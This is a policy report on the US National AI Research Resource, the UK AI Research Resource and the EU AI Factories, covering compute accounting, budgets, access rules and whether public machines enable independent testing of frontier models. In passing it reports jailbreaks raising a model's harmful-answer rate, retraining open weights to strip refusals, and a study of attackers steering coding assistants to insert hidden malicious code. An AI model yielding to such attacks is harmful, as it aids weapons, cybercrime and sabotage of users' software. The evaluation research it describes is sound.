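# Public computing programmes and independent oversight of AI: the US National AI Research Resource, the UK AI Research Resource and the EU AI Factories

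## Computing power, model evaluation and the units used to measure them

Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union pay for computers that researchers, companies and public bodies can use for artificial intelligence (AI) work. These public compute programmes are mainly meant to help science and industry, but they also matter for oversight. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, and outsiders know little about those models beyond what these frontier developers let them see. Could the AI computers that governments now own or rent give outsiders the means to check what these companies build?

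The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research. The pilot gives researchers time on federal computers and on computers that companies contribute.

The UK AI Research Resource dates from 2023, when the government chose the University of Bristol to host a new supercomputer. The machine's designers, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), describe it in *Isambard-AI*. The government plans to supplement such machines with cloud capacity rented from companies (*UK Compute Roadmap*, 2025).

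The EU launched its AI Factories in 2024 through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools money from the EU and participating countries for supercomputers. According to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025), the factories offer free support to start-ups and smaller firms that want to build AI products on those supercomputers.

Three government bodies might use such machines to test frontier models: the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. How useful the machines would be depends on what the tests involve.

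### Training, running and testing a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets the weights. The computer reads text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), predicts each next token, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this across trillions of tokens. Most of this work is multiplication, and most of the multiplications can happen at the same time, so graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of them at once, suit the job far better than ordinary processors.

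A publicly funded group trained Apertus, a Swiss language model with 70 billion weights in its larger version, on the Swiss national supercomputer Alps. Alps uses the same type of chip as Isambard-AI, Nvidia's GH200. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, report that the main run lasted about three months and used up to 4,096 chips. The group spent months beforehand preparing data and repairing software, and followed the main run with post-training, the shorter rounds of further training that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

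Running a finished model, called inference, takes much less arithmetic per token than training it, because the computer only makes predictions and doesn't adjust the weights. The weights still have to fit in the chips' fast memory. Stored at two bytes each, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes. Each GH200 has 96 gigabytes of that memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*, so the model needs at least two chips to run.

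Testing a model consists mostly of running it. The tester feeds it prompts, collects the answers and grades them, often with a second model that also needs chips. *Apertus* (2025) reports that its larger model gave harmful answers to about 10% of plain requests from HarmBench, a set of requests for help with things like weapons and cybercrime. The rate rose to about 36% when testers wrapped the requests in jailbreaks, wording devised to get round a model's refusals. Testing only plain requests therefore makes a model look safer than it is, but each additional method of attack requires running the model again. Some evaluations also retrain the model or let it work for hours on a long task.

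Evaluation and inference do not necessarily need the newest chips. Alps has a separate section of older Nvidia A100s, and Coles and colleagues report that the Apertus team used it for most of its evaluation and inference while training on the GH200s. They add that these jobs need less coordination between chips than training does, though their throughput is still high. The UK government linked testing to public computing early, writing of its new AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) that "running evaluations and advancing safety research will also depend on access to compute". The passage is reproduced on slides for an NHR PerfLab (2024) seminar on supercomputing.

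### GPU-hours and AI exaFLOPs

Public programmes hand out computing time in GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip running for one hour. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a safety study on removing dangerous material from training text, a full training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 chips. The main run for the larger Apertus model took around 6 million GPU-hours.

A training run accounts for only part of the computing time a project uses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million GPU-hours of logged training for the follow-up model, out of 9 million allocated to the whole project. The rest includes post-training, evaluation, trial runs and time when reserved chips stood idle.

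Governments prefer to describe their machines in AI exaFLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. An exaFLOP machine can do a billion billion of these each second. A petaFLOP is a thousandth of an exaFLOP, and a teraFLOP is a thousandth of a petaFLOP. The word "AI" means that the figure is for low-precision arithmetic. Climate simulations usually store each number in 64 bits, but AI models can use 16 or even 8, and chips process shorter numbers much faster. NVIDIA lists 34 teraFLOPs at 64 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits for its H100, the AI chip inside the GH200.

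Dividing a supercomputer's advertised AI performance by the rating of each chip gives an estimate of how many chips it has. Isambard-AI is rated at 21 AI exaFLOPs and each of its chips at 3,958 teraFLOPs (roughly 4 petaFLOPs), which gives about 5,300 chips. The actual number is 5,448, and the estimate is slightly low because the exact rating would be nearer 21.6 exaFLOPs. Over a full year (8,760 hours), the 5,448 chips could supply at most about 48 million GPU-hours, and repairs, maintenance and gaps between jobs reduce that total.

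### Why the headline figures run high

The 3,958 figure has an asterisk on Nvidia's specification sheet. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a guide for users of its cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values halve without it. Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when the weights contain zeros in a fixed pattern. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Most large models have no such pattern, so the realistic 8-bit peak is 1,979 teraFLOPs.

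Publicity for public machines uses both conventions. The NHR PerfLab slides give both "21 8-bit AI Exaflops" and a figure equal to 10.4 exaFLOPs for the main part of Isambard-AI. For JUPITER, the German supercomputer that is the base of one AI Factory, EuroHPC JU quotes up to 80 exaFLOPs and specifies 8-bit numbers and sparse matrices. NVIDIA quotes up to 90 for the same machine, and slides from a conference at ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, give 40. The UK government's roadmap explains AI exaFLOPs without mentioning precision or sparsity.

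Training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, for which an H100 without sparsity peaks at 989 teraFLOPs, but training falls well short of this. *Democratizing AI* (2025) cites an Nvidia test in which a GH200 reached 813 teraFLOPs on plain matrix multiplication, close to the best case. Real training runs do worse because chips wait for data from memory, the network and each other, and software adds further delays.

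Apertus's developers estimate that training the larger model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations in about 6 million GPU-hours, or 312 teraFLOPs per chip. The speed they measured separately on 4,096 chips implies nearly the same rate. This rate is 32% of the 16-bit peak and 8% of the 3,958 teraFLOPs used for the headline figure.

Other teams' results are both higher and lower. *Deep Ignorance* reports reaching 56% of the 16-bit peak on 128 chips. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady running on a newer Nvidia chip, and 18% when slow restarts are included. The teams do not all count operations the same way, so small differences mean little.

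The speed given for Isambard-AI therefore depends on how it is calculated or measured. Every figure in the table except the last is 5,448 chips multiplied by a speed per chip. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reports the last figure, which was measured with Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the world's supercomputers.

| Way of counting | Isambard-AI, in exaFLOPs |
|---|---|
| 8-bit peak with sparsity (the government's "AI exaFLOPs") | 21.6 |
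| 8-bit peak without sparsity | 10.8 |
| 16-bit peak without sparsity | 5.4 |
| The speed Apertus reached in training on the same type of chip | 1.7 |
| 64-bit speed on Linpack | 0.2 |

Inference speed is the figure that matters for testing, but the table does not list it. Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to it, because a chip generating an answer one token at a time often spends longer fetching weights from memory than multiplying them.

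### H100-equivalents and training compute

GPU-hours don't account for differences between chips, and an hour on an old chip provides much less computing than an hour on a new one. To compare fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same capacity. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, divides each chip's peak 8-bit performance by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOPs. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOPs, counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

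Isambard-AI has roughly 5,400 H100-equivalents of computing power, one for each chip. Dividing its advertised 21 exaFLOPs by Epoch's figure of 1,979 teraFLOPs per H100 gives 10,600, about twice the correct number, because the advertised figure includes sparsity and Epoch's does not. H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak performance and do not reflect differences in memory and networking.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas exaFLOPs measure computing speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to estimate training compute.

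One way to estimate the total operations in a run is to multiply the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that peak the run achieved. *Thomson* (2026) applies this to a small retraining job: 16 chips × 10,674 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second × 30% comes to 1.15 × 10^20 operations.

The other method estimates the total from the number of weights and training tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the correction. For Apertus, this gives 6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the developers' more detailed estimate.

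The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model and notify the Commission, among other duties. At the speed Apertus reached, the whole of Isambard-AI would need about 68 days to perform 10^25 operations.

Erben and colleagues support the measure for identifying the most advanced models, but warn that its link with capability has weakened. Some newer models do a lot of extra computing while they work out an answer, which a training total leaves out. The extra computing also makes each test question more expensive to run.

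### Closed and open-weight models

A public computer is much more useful to testers if they can run the model on it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a suitable machine. Testers can then repeat experiments, look at the numbers inside the model as it runs, or retrain it to stop refusing requests and see how it behaves. The developers of Apertus assume that others can remove safety training in this way. They published their training code and the means to rebuild the training data, as well as the weights.

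The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders send the model questions and receive answers. The model runs on chips owned by the developer or its cloud partners. Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and that some of these partners also sell access to the models directly. A government tester with thousands of chips can use them to write test questions, grade answers or run the simulated computers on which a model attempts its tasks, but the closed model runs elsewhere unless the developer agrees to install it on a government machine.

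### Four parts of independence

An evaluation is independent when the developer cannot control the tester through money, access, equipment or staff. A tester can be independent in some of these ways but not others.

Money is the most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. A testing firm that relies on fees from developers has a reason to keep them happy. A body with a public budget does not need their business, but it does depend on ministers.

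Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or could earn far more by joining one. A public tester needs enough of these people on its staff to design the tests and judge what the developer tells it.

Access covers which version of a model a tester can use, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. The developer of a closed model controls all of this unless a law or contract requires otherwise. Even a tester with a reserved share of a national supercomputer (time allocated outside open competition) may still need the developer's permission to begin.

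Public compute programmes can directly supply the equipment needed for model evaluation. A tester that works on a developer's servers relies on the developer to keep them running, and may also reveal its questions before the test is over. Grading can create a similar dependence. RealToxicityPrompts, one of the tests in *Apertus*, originally scored answers through an online service run by Google. The Apertus developers replaced that service with a downloadable model so that they could run the whole test themselves, and cut the set of prompts to a tenth. They warn that their results cannot be compared directly with scores on the standard version.

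## The US National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF) assembles the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) from computers owned by other organisations, because NAIRR has no large computer of its own. The NSF has far less money for this than NAIRR's planners requested.

### The 2023 plan

In 2020 Congress told NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to set up a task force on a shared computing service for AI research. The worry was that few people outside large companies and rich universities could get the computers and data needed for leading AI work. The task force had twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations.

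The NAIRR Task Force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data, software and training. The government would spend it in rounds of $750 million every two years, so that researchers always had some recent equipment. The body running the service would need another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation would cost $5 million a year.

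The task force proposed that federal agencies pay a range of providers to supply computing, rather than fund a single national AI supercomputer. An independent operator would run the website, handle applications and help users. The task force made "trustworthy AI" one of four goals, along with innovation, a more diverse pool of researchers and greater capacity. It expected wider access to help people who audit and test AI systems as well as people who build them.

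### The pilot and the bills in Congress

The task force wanted Congress to authorise and fund the full service at once, with a pilot running alongside it so researchers could get started. Congress did not act, and the pilot went ahead without the full service. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to start the pilot, and NSF (2024) announced the launch on 24 January.

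The pilot was meant to last two years. By September 2024 the House Science Committee had approved the CREATE AI Act, which would have established NAIRR in law (Axios, 2024). That version never became law. In June 2026 the committee approved a new version by 29 votes to 0 and sent it to the full House.

The new text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), requires NSF's director to set up a permanent NAIRR if the director judges the pilot a success. Its stated purposes are to advance AI research, develop skills and expand research capacity. They do not include testing AI systems, although the operator would have to train new users in safety and trustworthiness.

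The bill's eligibility rules matter more for oversight. Universities, nonprofit institutions and federal agencies would qualify. Agency staff, including government model testers, could apply if they showed that their work required access. A private testing company would find it harder to qualify, because small businesses are eligible only if they have already received federal funding, unless the heads of NSF and the White House science office add a category for them. The bill authorises no sum of money, and it lets NSF charge fees for use beyond a free tier.

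Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who offered the new text, is also working on a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Roll Call (2026), the draft would write NAIRR and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, into law. It would also override many state AI laws. NAIRR won every vote in committee as a standalone measure, but it may lose some if it is tied to a dispute over state powers.

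### The operations centre

In September 2025, without waiting for the bill, NSF invited bids to run an operations centre, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended. The San Diego Supercomputer Center won and will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced the five-year, $35 million award on 1 September 2026. Dan Stanzione, who heads the Texas centre, was a member of the task force that wrote the 2023 plan.

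By then the pilot had run past its original end date of January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. The new centre will build a single website for the service, train and support users, and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply the computers. It will also take over work from the pilot as NAIRR becomes permanent.

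The $35 million award does not pay for GPU-hours. Under the terms in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the centre may not use it to buy or run the researchers' computers, hold competitions for new ones, or do its own research. The award averages $7 million a year, about an eighth of the lowest figure the task force gave for running the service. The gap is somewhat smaller in practice because NSF separately supports the teams that already run parts of the pilot.

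### What NAIRR costs

NSF's main AI budget pages do not show NAIRR's total cost, because the agency pays for most of it under other headings. In the AI chapter of its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF promises support for moving NAIRR beyond the pilot stage but gives no separate figure for it. The previous year's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives no separate figure either.

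Both chapters give totals for all of NSF's AI work, including research grants and education. The total was $636 million in fiscal 2024 and $965 million in fiscal 2025. NSF requested $655 million for each of 2026 and 2027, about a third less than the 2025 total, but Congress decides how much the agency gets.

The Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, the part of NSF that oversees NAIRR and funds shared computing for scientists, spent $249 million on all its programmes in fiscal 2025, according to slides from NSF (2026). The task force's plan averaged about $430 million a year for NAIRR alone, so the office's total spending would have covered less than 60% of it.

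Other NSF funding helps NAIRR indirectly. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, which the operations centre will work with. NSF also wants $81 million in 2027 to continue building a large new computing facility that the Texas centre leads. Bruch's article presents this facility as a source of computing for NAIRR users.

Public funding can also be cut for political reasons. Government Executive reports that NSF began ending grants in large numbers in April 2025, after the Trump administration's cost-cutting team judged them too focused on diversity. Some of the cancelled grants were for research on detecting deepfakes. Any evaluator who relied on NSF would have to plan for such cancellations.

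### The federal machines

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Michael, Middelkoop and Hart, 2026) lists the computers open to applicants in January 2026. Five university-run systems have H100-generation chips.

| System | Host | H100-generation chips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | 456 |
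| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 |
| Total | | 1,360 |

Isambard-AI in Bristol has four times as many chips as the 1,360 in the American machines. The American chips are also spread over five sites, so no researcher can use them together for one large training run. Running continuously, they would supply about 12 million GPU-hours a year, twice what the main run for the larger Apertus model took. NAIRR users get less than that because some of the machines are also available through another NSF programme.

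The list also includes about 900 Nvidia A100s and about 1,200 older or less powerful chips. The Department of Energy also provides a test site at Argonne National Laboratory with unusual AI processors from companies such as Cerebras and Groq.

This collection is very small for training a frontier model but ample for testing open-weight models, provided a team can get the computing hours.

### What companies contribute

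NSF counts 28 non-governmental partners, and its NAIRR page lists what each offered for the pilot. The table shows the largest offers of computing and the offers from frontier developers.

| Contributor | Offer |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, of which $24 million is time on its DGX Cloud servers |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, with access to leading models, including OpenAI's |
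| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours |
| Cerebras | Time on its own AI systems, up to four exaFLOPs |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours towards training a model for science |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects, and up to $250,000 for colleges that mainly serve minority students |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change |

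Seven of the offers have a stated dollar value, totalling about $57 million. Nvidia and Microsoft offered $50 million of that. Some offers did not stay open throughout. In January 2026 Michael and colleagues listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause", so the servers of Nvidia, the largest donor, were apparently closed to new applicants for a time.

Voltage Park, which rents out AI chips, joined the programme in July 2025. *Voltage Park Partners with US National Science Foundation* (Brooks, 2025) describes its gift as one million hours on Nvidia H100s for work in fields such as health, climate and engineering. That equals about 114 chips running for a year. It would be enough for 64 training runs the size of the run in *Deep Ignorance*, the safety study on filtering training text, but only a sixth of the main Apertus run.

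Voltage Park's hours can run any open-weight model, whereas credits from OpenAI or Anthropic buy only answers from a closed one.

### How researchers get hours

Applicants ask for computing time, not money. They write a proposal of no more than three pages explaining what they want to do, how many GPU-hours or credits it needs and how they worked that out. NSF accepts proposals at any time, with a review round roughly every month. At least two reviewers judge how well each project fits NAIRR's priorities, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team is ready to start and needs the resources.

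A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines. Every organisation that supplies computing, including the companies, has a representative on the committee. Applicants who want only government computers can ask to be hidden from the private partners. This could matter to a team planning to test a partner's product, since the company would otherwise see the request in advance. If the chosen machine is full, the organisers move the project to another, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

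The whole process can take three months, plus up to three weeks to set up an account. Researchers must use their computing time within 12 months. Teams that need to try out a machine first can request a smaller start-up grant, which lasts up to three months. Reviewers decide on these requests within two weeks. University courses and joint projects with companies have separate routes.

Some rules would be awkward for an evaluator. Users must work through an eligible organisation in the US, though most of the machines are open to non-citizens. They must publish the products of their research, and NSF lists the project leaders and their allocations on the pilot's website. This openness suits most science, but an evaluator often needs to keep its questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them, and may not want to publish a method for getting dangerous answers out of a model.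 The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead a secure branch of NAIRR, but it is meant for research on sensitive data such as medical records. Michael and colleagues do not mention any share reserved for testing, so an evaluator would compete with all other applicants.

Grants vary widely in size. AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a short summary of Nvidia's own account, gives the company's usual allocation as at least four DGX servers for at least a month. Each server has eight GPUs, so this is at least 23,000 GPU-hours. Voltage Park's million hours would cover about 43 grants of that size. At the small end, the slides give the example of a class of 150 students who need 3,000 GPU-hours for a final project.

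### Who uses it

NSF and the Department of Energy chose the first 35 projects in May 2024. Of these, 27 went to NSF-funded machines, most of them to the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, according to its operator, NCSA. The other eight went to Energy Department systems.

The pilot had reached more than 400 research teams and educators after 18 months and, according to Bruch, about 900 across all 50 states after two and a half years. In its announcement of the operations centre, NSF counts more than 800 research projects, along with thousands of students and other users.

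*Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) gives several reasons why many AI researchers had been reluctant to use national machines. AI conferences set one deadline after another, and a shared machine with a queue may not be free when a group needs it. Researchers applying for access have to predict their results, which is hard when the work is exploratory. Learning a new system also takes time, so many groups prefer a small cluster of their own, even if graduate students have to repair it.

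The same workshop found that most academic AI projects need only a small or medium amount of computing. NAIRR's short proposals and start-up grants suit these projects well, and would also suit much safety testing.

### How much of the work concerns safety

One of NAIRR's four official goals is to "advance AI interpretability, security and trust". Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. The other goals are faster discovery, a larger AI workforce and wider use of public and private computing.

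The pilot's stated aims used to include "advancing safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", according to an earlier description quoted by Gil and Jha. The priorities for applicants have changed similarly. An older list on Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* page had a separate item for research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. In the 2026 slides, interpretability, security and trust share one of six items with AI methods for scientific discovery, and the word "safety" does not appear in the list. Safety researchers can still apply, and the slides suggest testing existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as a suitable project.

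The first call was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to MeriTalk, but its wording left room for a wide range of work. The 35 winners included research on the safety of language models and on artificial data that protects privacy, as well as a model for aquatic science and a tool for identifying farm pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

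NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reviews the pilot's progress with counts of teams and students, and describes five projects in detail:

- A vision and language model for recognising insects, weeds and plant diseases, which researchers are training on 134 million captioned images.
- A model that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer.
- A study of whether attackers can manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output still looks normal.
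- The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for examining the internal calculations of large language models.
- A simulated environment that tests whether AI systems can tie and untie knots.

Two of the five are relevant to safety, because the coding study is security research and the inference service supports interpretability. The knot project is also an evaluation, but it tests spatial reasoning, not safety.

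Two in five is a poor guide to the other 900 or so teams because NSF picked these projects to show the programme at its best. Even if NSF had picked the five at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

The offers from companies suggest a share lower than 40%. OpenAI's $1 million for safety, evaluation and social effects is less than 2% of the $57 million in offers with a stated value. Microsoft's credits also come with tools for research on fairness, privacy and security, and IBM contributes tests of AI safety and trust. But few of the offers are specifically for safety research, and most of NSF's own examples are in science, medicine and education. Work on safety, security or interpretability is therefore probably a minority of what NAIRR supports, though not a negligible one.

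Even less of it is likely to be independent evaluation of frontier models. NSF does not describe any of the five projects as a test of a frontier developer's closed model. The partnership's federal testing expertise comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose listed role is to advise on testing and risk management for running the pilot.

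## The UK AI Research Resource

Unlike the NSF, the UK government has chosen and paid for new AI supercomputers. Universities house and run the machines, and researchers, small firms and public bodies use them free of charge. Together they form the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which opened in July 2025. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most public research money, handles applications. It shared final decisions with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose role has since passed to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

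### The machines in Bristol and Cambridge

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, cost the government £225 million. It has 5,448 chips in groups of four, called nodes. Each node has 384 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold two copies of the larger Apertus model.

According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, the government confirmed the funding in late 2023, early users got access to a small first section in late 2024, and the full machine took its first real users in August 2025. Supercomputers of this size usually take three to five years to build. Bristol saved time by putting the computer in prefabricated units that look like shipping containers, with no building around them.

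Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel Data Centre GPU Max 1550 chips. It had supported more than 350 projects by January 2026, according to the press release *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). In it, the government promised £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold.

That money paid for Zenith, which Cambridge launched in June 2026. It cost about a sixth as much as Isambard-AI. Zenith uses AMD's MI355X chips, with eight in each node, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. The total number of chips is harder to find. BeBeez (2026) reported at the launch that Cambridge had not revealed the precise specifications, so outsiders cannot convert Zenith's capacity into H100-equivalents or check the sixfold claim. On 15 October, UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on the Gateway route, the easiest way into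 AIRR.

Public supercomputers drop quickly in the world rankings. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the year to November 2026, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

Official figures for the cost differ. Salmon gives £250 million for the initial stage. The call for the machine's first users, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), gives £300 million for the same stage. The government's guidance page, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, gives about £350 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030, which probably includes some running costs.

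### The Edinburgh supercomputer

The UK's largest planned machine for general science has a longer and more troubled history. The government first committed to building an exascale computer in a 2018 UKRI plan, according to techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*. An exascale computer reaches one exaFLOP on 64-bit numbers, about five times Isambard-AI's speed.

The Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site for the supercomputer. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 shelved the project within weeks, saying that its predecessor had never set aside the money. The two parties argued about this for a long time, as Salmon recounts. Labour then revived the project in its 2025 Spending Review, with up to £750 million.

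The UK government planned to switch on the successor to ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer, in 2027 and expected it to rank among the five fastest machines of 2025. The new machine will run AI jobs as well as simulations of physical systems, but it is not part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), and its main users will be scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic.

### Twenty times the capacity by 2030

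In its July 2025 roadmap the government promised to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 AI exaFLOPs to 420 by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. Yearly spending would pass £300 million in 2029. If officials count the new capacity as they counted Isambard-AI's, at 8-bit precision with sparsity, 420 exaFLOPs is about 106,000 H100-equivalents.

Isambard-AI cost about £11 million per AI exaFLOP. A budget of £1 billion for the remaining 399 exaFLOPs allows £2.5 million each, so the price has to fall by about three-quarters. Chips do get cheaper for the speed they offer. The target could also become easier to meet on paper, because the roadmap does not specify the numerical precision and Nvidia now quotes 4-bit speeds for its newer chips. Switching to 4-bit figures would roughly double the reported speed without making the same chip any faster at 8-bit work.

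The government wants to own some of this capacity and rent the rest. It plans to use the dedicated supercomputers mainly for training, and the cloud for inference and intermittent demand. In February 2026, DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026) gave suppliers early notice of a cloud contract worth about £250 million including tax. One company would manage the service, buying time from several cloud providers and linking them to AIRR's application website. DSIT expected the contract to run from June 2026 to March 2029, with a possible one-year extension. In late July, DSIT still described the cloud service as forthcoming.

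In the meantime, a small pilot offered small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 of cloud credits each. They had one week to apply, from 17 to 24 July 2026. *Cloud access call* (2026) provided for about 20 winners, so the pilot is worth at most about £8 million. If too many good applications came in, officials would draw lots. Universities, charities and public bodies could not apply.

The biggest purchase is a new AI supercomputer that will cost £750 million, the same sum as the Edinburgh machine, with which it is easily confused. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced it in June 2026. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) places it within a £1.1 billion plan that also aims to support British chip companies. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), an invitation to possible hosts, divides the budget as follows:

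| Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|
| New types of inference chip, which the government promises in advance to buy | £150 million |
| Further specialised hardware for the later phase | £250 million |
| Chips from an established maker, plus the data centre | £350 million |

More than half of the money is therefore for less proven hardware, which makes the machine partly an industrial subsidy. The machine's emphasis on inference could still help testers, though they would first have to get their models and tools working on unfamiliar chips.

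DSIT expects the first phase of the new machine in early 2028 and the full service in the financial year 2029–30. In August 2026 it was still looking for a host, and it told applicants that the process did not commit the government to anything. Together, the machine and the cloud contract would cost about £1 billion, roughly all the money promised for the expansion. By December 2026 Zenith was the only supercomputer the government had added to AIRR since the roadmap, and most of the growth will have to come in the last two years before the deadline.

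### Access routes

AIRR gives its users computing time but no money. Applications for the smallest grants are open all year, and applications for larger ones open in rounds with a closing date.

| Route | Who it serves | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Total on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in any sector, especially newcomers | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | No fixed total |
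| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms developing a product | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | No fixed total |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger teams | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 2 million |
| AI for Science | Teams working on national science priorities | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 8 million |
| Open Access (closed July 2026) | Researchers and AI developers in any sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 8 million |
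| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that the government's investment unit selects | Up to 1 million | Not published | Not published |

One million GPU-hours is about 2% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, and the same amount that the cloud company Voltage Park offered to the entire US pilot. The largest Open Access award, 1.4 million hours, is about 3% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

One official reads each Gateway grant application, and successful applicants can expect to start work within about a month, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. People who have never used AIRR get priority.

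The selection process for larger grants is more elaborate. In the Innovator and Open Access rounds, each applicant marked about five other applicants' proposals, and anyone who failed to do so lost their own bid. UKRI gave applicants proposals from a different pool than their own, so that nobody could gain by marking down a rival. Officials then sorted the bids into three tiers and used partial lotteries to choose among those of similar quality. The AI for Science call, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, used two independent expert reviewers instead, followed by the same tiers and lotteries.

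These rules have mixed consequences for anyone who wants to test AI models. Officials make the final choice, whereas companies that donate computing have seats on NAIRR's matching committee. But an evaluator who applied to Open Access would have to describe the planned tests to competing applicants, some of whom could be AI companies, and many tests need secrecy that this might compromise.

Private testing firms face a further obstacle because the government treats free computing hours as a subsidy. Under *AI open access call* (2026), these hours may cover at most 70% of a small firm's costs on a feasibility study or industrial research, and at most 45% on work closer to a finished product. The firm pays the rest. Universities are exempt from these limits. UKRI can also pause any project to make room for urgent national needs.

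### Start-ups and the Sovereign AI unit

The Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital fund inside government. It has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies, and it can also give them time on AIRR. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names the first seven it backed. Callosum, which makes software infrastructure for AI, received an investment, and the other six received computing time:

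- Prima Mente, which applies AI to biology and brain disease
- Doubleword, which makes AI models cheaper to run
- Cosine, which builds a coding assistant
- Cursive, which generates online content in real time
- Odyssey, which trains models to predict how the physical world behaves
- Twig, which designs microbes in automated laboratories

None of the six is a testing company. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* does list "trust & assurance" among the unit's focus areas, alongside health, scientific discovery, computing efficiency, new kinds of model and technology with both civilian and military uses. A start-up that checks other companies' models could fit under "trust & assurance", but it would still have to show that it could grow into a sizeable business, because the unit judges applicants partly on their route to expansion.

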